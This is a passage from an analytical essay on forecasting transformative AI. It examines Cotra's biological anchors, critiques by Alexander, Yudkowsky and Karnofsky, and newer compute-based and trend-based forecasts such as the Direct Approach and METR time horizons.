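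The same timing also limits how many "hard steps" there were, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete all of them, each step takes about the same time regardless of its difficulty, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth had roughly a billion years left when humans appeared, which is too long for there to have been many hard steps. With seven, only about a fifth of the successful planets would have finished this early. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that very probably at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, covers recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may be less improbable than Carter thought.

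This evidence weakens the objection without removing it, because even one hard step could have required an enormous amount of luck. Erdil estimates that correcting for this luck would raise the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, to 1e47 FLOP. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if the important abilities all appeared in the last ten million years, because the last hard step was probably about 300 million years ago.

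### A hypothesis and an upper bound

People use the figure of 1e41 FLOP either as a hypothesis that the minimum compute required is near evolution's total, or as an upper bound, meaning only that this much compute would be enough. Cotra thought the upper bound was 90% likely to hold. The success of models trained with a tiny fraction of 1e41 FLOP counts against the hypothesis but supports the bound.

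The missing environment and the possibility of luck mainly affect the bound. If either adds many orders of magnitude, 1e41 FLOP would not be enough to rerun evolution. That would be a reason to move weight from evolution to "none of these", since the rerun would need more compute than the evolution hypothesis allows. The neural-network hypotheses don't involve rerunning evolution, so this would not be a reason to lower their weight.

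Cotra also supports her bound with an argument that neither objection addresses. With 1e41 FLOP, a company could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any in 2020, on far more data than the usual trends suggest it would need. She saw little reason to be confident that such a run would fail. That confidence has since become harder to justify, because much smaller increases in compute have brought large gains in ability.

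The 10% assigned to "none of these" covers two possibilities. The first, that 2020 methods would work but only with more than 1e41 FLOP, now looks very unlikely. The second is that they would not work at any scale because they lack some essential idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that forecasters should discard the biological anchors because progress depends on new paradigms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no paradigm shift had occurred by early 2026 and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. This makes the second possibility less likely too, but by a smaller amount, since an essential ability could still be missing.

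When transformative AI arrives depends heavily on whether the obstacle is a shortage of compute or a missing idea. Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century, and she called this assumption somewhat conservative. It is reasonable if compute is the obstacle, but somebody could find a missing idea at any time, and it might then need little compute.

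The likelihood ratios used for the neural networks give a rough idea of how far the weights should fall. If the lifetime hypothesis gets the same likelihood as the short horizon, and the genome, evolution and "none of these" get the same likelihood as the long one, the last three fall from 11% each to between 6% and 7%. Evolution should probably fall further, because it requires far more compute than today's runs use. Halving its likelihood again leaves it with about 3%, the weight Hobbhahn gave it on the grounds that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. These cuts apply only to the "not yet" weights, because the "within two" weights already reflect the same successes.

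## Whether the weights still matter

The weights matter to a forecast only as far as changing them moves the date. On the simplified curves, the mixture's median requirement is about 10^34.8 FLOP with the 2020 weights and about 10^31.7 FLOP with the "within two" weights. The second figure lies above the window those weights assume because this test changes only the weights and doesn't truncate the curves. The gap of 3.1 orders of magnitude is probably close to the largest a defensible reweighting could produce.

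### From orders of magnitude to years

Turning the gap into years takes a growth rate for effective compute, which Tom Davidson's takeoff model at Open Philanthropy defines as software multiplied by physical compute. The conversion is

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives two growth rates: the 3.6-fold a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, and the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI later estimated. The gap would take 5.6 years to cross at the first rate and 3.0 at the second. The table starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and shows when steady growth would reach each median.

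| Yearly growth in effective compute | Date with 2020 weights | Date with "within two" weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (the rate that fits Cotra's median date) | 2052 | 2043 | 9 years |
| 3.6-fold (expected in 2020, by Alexander's account) | 2040 | 2035 | 5.6 years |
| 10.7-fold (later estimate) | 2031 | 2028 | 3.0 years |

Alexander uses 3.6 both here and for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in *physical* compute alone, so one of the two may be a slip. Steady growth at that rate would also reach Cotra's median requirement in 2040, not in 2052 as she forecast, though growth that started fast and then slowed could explain the difference. If her average was nearer 2.3-fold, the weights mattered more to the original forecast than Alexander's figure implies.

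Growth still affects the date more than the weights do. Raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by nine years under the 2020 weights, while changing the weights brings it forward by three to six years.

That comparison starts in 2020, however, and training runs have since covered much of the distance. The 3.1 orders of magnitude between the two medians were about a quarter of the distance from GPT-3 to the 2020 median. If an ordinary frontier run today is equivalent to 10^28.9 FLOP on the 2020 scale, they are more than half of the distance that remains. At 10.7-fold growth a year, reaching the median would take nearly six more years under the 2020 weights and less than three under the "within two" weights.

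The later growth rate may also be too high for some companies. Going from GPT-3's compute to 1e26 FLOP in six years means growing 2.6-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. With threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute would then have grown about eightfold a year, and the gap would amount to three and a half years. If limits on money or electricity slow growth further, each order of magnitude will take longer to cross and the weights will matter more.

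Most of the gap comes from assuming that the requirement is near. Applying the likelihood ratios used for the network, genome and evolution hypotheses to the "not yet" weights instead lowers the median from about 10^35.2 to about 10^34. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that difference amounts to little more than a year.

### Whether the high and low anchors cancel

Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly affected the forecast. The highest and lowest cancel out, leaving a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days near the average, so a forecaster could use that anchor alone and get almost the same answer.

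The simplified curves support this for the median. The medium-horizon network alone has a median of 10^34.5, compared with 10^34.8 for the whole mixture, a difference of about four months at the faster growth rate. But the cancellation depends on Cotra's weights, which put 35% on hypotheses below the medium horizon and 35% on those above it, including "none of these". Evidence that bears on only one side would make those weights unequal.

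The cancellation also fails away from the middle of the distribution. The full mixture gives about an 18% chance that 1e31 FLOP or less would be enough, while the medium-horizon network alone gives 8%. The chance that even 1e38 FLOP would fall short is 28% in the full mixture and 8% with the medium-horizon network alone. Anyone deciding how seriously to prepare for an early or very late arrival would therefore get a different answer from the single anchor than from the full mixture.

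Alexander blames the late forecast mainly on an underestimate of algorithmic progress. By Alexander's account, Cotra put it at 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI puts it at threefold. If the 3.6-fold growth rate is right, this difference explains about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replacing Cotra's estimate with Epoch's, and changing nothing else, would raise growth to about 8.3-fold a year and move the date in the table from 2040 to 2032. That supports Alexander's diagnosis, at least for the simplified model.

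One piece of Alexander's own evidence counts against his view. Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, originally gave a date of about 2040, and Alexander cites a recalculation with Epoch AI's growth figures that gives 2030. But the recalculation also used a lower compute requirement for full automation, cut from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP on the view that AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks. Faster growth alone moved the central date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. So in the recalculation, the requirement, which the anchors are supposed to estimate, mattered at least as much as growth.

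The judgment that Cotra's date is "too late" also relies on other forecasts, since transformative AI has not yet arrived. Alexander compares the date with current opinion, which ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That opinion is better informed than any available in 2020, but a forecast that agrees with it could still be wrong.

A less disputable fault is that Cotra's model understated the uncertainty in its growth rates. Alexander quotes Hobbhahn's complaint that she entered the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms as single values instead of distributions. With the 2020 weights unchanged, the growth rates in the table give dates from 2031 to 2052. Alexander says the model gave today's median forecast less than a 10% chance. A model that allowed for that range of growth rates would have given early dates a higher probability. Hobbhahn's timelines have since shortened further,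 and a December 2023 note added to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives a median of 2030 or earlier.

### Whether the average is tied to anything

Critics of Alexander's defence object to the averaging itself. Averaging several estimates of one quantity reduces noise, provided each estimate has some connection to the quantity. A rough calculation that multiplies five numbers, each off by about a factor of two, will typically be off by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors offset each other. But if one of the numbers has nothing to do with the answer, estimating the other four carefully won't help. Nematodes dominate the evolution anchor, and the critics see this as a sign of this problem, because it is hard to believe that the number of worms had much to do with how human intelligence arose.

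The worms make little difference to the forecast. Dropping the evolution hypothesis and redistributing its weight lowers the median by about half an order of magnitude, or six months at the faster growth rate. Critics argue that a method that included the worm figure may include other bad numbers that are harder to spot. That's a fair suspicion, but the other inputs still have to be checked. When they are, the assumption about model size looks poor and the short effective horizons look fairly good.

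Yudkowsky made a more general case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that computers and brains use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either of them uses it.

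On this view, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they have no good measure of the second and almost no information about the third. A brain is one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods are quite unlike an engineer's.

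Yudkowsky also predicted that the estimates would be too high. As knowledge accumulates and researchers look for more efficient methods, the least compute known to be sufficient should fall. The brain's computation is also a poor lower limit. A brain can carry out only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, so it relies on enormous numbers of neurons working in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel work by doing it in sequence, but slow parts working in parallel cannot always imitate a long sequence. A skilled designer should therefore need fewer operations than a brain uses.

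The essay tests Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two or three years, a program built with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false. The later measurements of algorithmic progress also indicate that Cotra's rate was too slow, and the usefulness of models far smaller than a brain is consistent with the prediction about direction.

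Yudkowsky's own expectations about deep learning were less accurate. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop yielding gains not far beyond GPT-3, but progress since then has come largely from scaling and refining that family of models. Effective compute has been a useful measure within that family. The 20-watt comparison is therefore a strong argument against taking constants from biology, such as 1e16 FLOP per subjective second or 1e41 FLOP for evolution, but a much weaker one against using compute to measure the distance between one model and the next.

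### Bounds in place of a date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism but still defends the method. He grants that Cotra's calculation proceeds as if developers would train one huge model by trial and error on very long tasks, and as if compute were the only serious obstacle. He thinks neither is likely. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data, then grow broader as people improved their designs, which describes fairly well what has happened since.

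Karnofsky contrasts the method with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra left out influences that were obvious at the time, such as the difficulty of building training environments, so her median is not a best guess at the year. The calculation can show that a long delay would be surprising. On her projections, companies could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems.

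From this he derived probabilities, along with the range he would find reasonable in someone else:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

A reader who uses the anchors this way needs only some of the weights. The late bound depends on whether the largest amounts of compute would be enough. Cotra judged this 80% likely for the long-horizon network's compute and 90% likely for evolution's. The bound doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining weight among the lifetime, the genome and the shorter horizons.

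The growth rate does make a difference. From 10^28.9 today, growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach the long-horizon median of 10^38 in about nine years. But physical compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold in that time, so the late bound depends on how long companies can keep paying for it.

The method sets no comparable limit on how early transformative AI could arrive. Karnofsky acknowledges that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the huge training runs unnecessary. His unwillingness to go above 50% for 2036 therefore rested on a separate argument, that every case he had heard for an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, and the shorter forecasts that followed it, have weakened that argument considerably.

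### Requirements without a brain

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement without any figure for the brain. Epoch AI built a forecast on it in 2023, using scientific paper writing as a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it cheaply.

The calculation starts from the formula for pretraining loss that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The part of the loss above the irreducible minimum measures how far a model's text differs, per token, from the human text it imitates. The larger this excess, the fewer tokens a judge needs to see before deciding that a machine wrote them. If the judge needs a whole paper's worth of tokens to tell, the model can reason reliably over that length. Epoch AI calls this length *k* and gives it an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It also estimates, with wide uncertainty, that people need about 53 times as many tokens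 as an ideal judge. Together, *k* and this factor determine the allowable excess, and the formula then gives the least compute that achieves it.

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the approach, treats the result as an upper bound because a company might find an easier way to automate research than imitating researchers exactly. Epoch AI therefore moves every estimate towards 1e25 FLOP, so an upper bound of 1e32 becomes an estimate of 1e30. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI is 2029. There is a 57% chance that it arrives by 2030, and a 10% chance that it won't arrive by 2084.

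This replaces a guess about brains with a guess about *k*, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. With the exponents Epoch AI uses, the relation works out to

compute ∝ (*k* / slowdown)^(1/α + 1/β) ≈ (*k* / slowdown)^6.5

Making the task ten times longer multiplies the compute required by about three million. Before the adjustment towards 1e25, the 80% range for *k* alone covers about thirteen orders of magnitude, as wide as the gap between Cotra's discounted lifetime median and evolution. The Direct Approach also keeps the rest of her structure, with separate projections for spending, hardware and algorithms. Its advantage is that *k* describes something researchers can test, whereas nobody can observe how much of evolution's computation was necessary.

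Other forecasters extend trends in what AI can already do. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast drew on METR's time horizons, and the forecasters had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

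That decision affects the forecast much as the effective horizon did for Cotra. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in late 2025. If horizons double every seven months, they reach a working month of about 167 hours in late 2028 and a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. Choosing a year over a month delays the forecast by two years, while a twelvefold increase in Cotra's horizon delays hers by about one year at 10.7-fold annual growth.

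The project later added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. With those numbers, the remainder would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. The forecasters find this threshold easier to choose than a time horizon, but the current speed-up is hard to measure, and estimates of it rest partly on employees' self-reports.

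Neither trend relies on the number of synapses in a brain. But the project's full model uses each one to set the effective compute that an automated coder requires, then projects when companies will have that much. The forecasters have kept Cotra's accounting and replaced her anchors with evidence from current systems. This seems the better choice for forecasting dates in the next few years. If the trends stall because AI lacks some ability that software tasks don't test, the anchors would again be one of the few guides to how much more compute might be needed.

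### Checks on a proposed set of weights

A compute requirement means little without the year of the algorithms it assumes. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, Davidson's model assumes 2022 algorithms, and the Direct Approach assumes 2023 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the recalculation's 2e32 FLOP becomes about 2e33 on Cotra's scale, close to the median for the genome hypothesis. Without this conversion, the figure would seem to favour the short-horizon network.

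The easiest way to catch double counting is to list each observation beside the number it changed. For example, Epoch AI had already lowered the probability of low compute requirements in the Direct Approach because runs of about 1e25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Averaging the Direct Approach's results with the "not yet" weights, as if the two were independent, counts some of the same runs twice. Removing one observation at a time and recalculating shows how much the answer depends on each.

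Changing the definition of success can move the forecast date more than changing any of the weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year difference is far larger than anything in the sensitivity table. Forecasters should therefore specify which ability their weights apply to, and whether the date refers to the first model that has it, its widespread use or a measurable effect on the economy.

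The anchors are not independent. Every hypothesis except evolution and "none of these" uses the same estimate of the brain's speed, 1e15 FLOP per second, so an error in that estimate shifts nearly all of them in the same direction, and the high and low anchors can't cancel it out. Raising the estimate to 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's range, raises the median of the mixture by about 3.1 orders of magnitude, as much as the gap between the 2020 weights and the "within two" weights.
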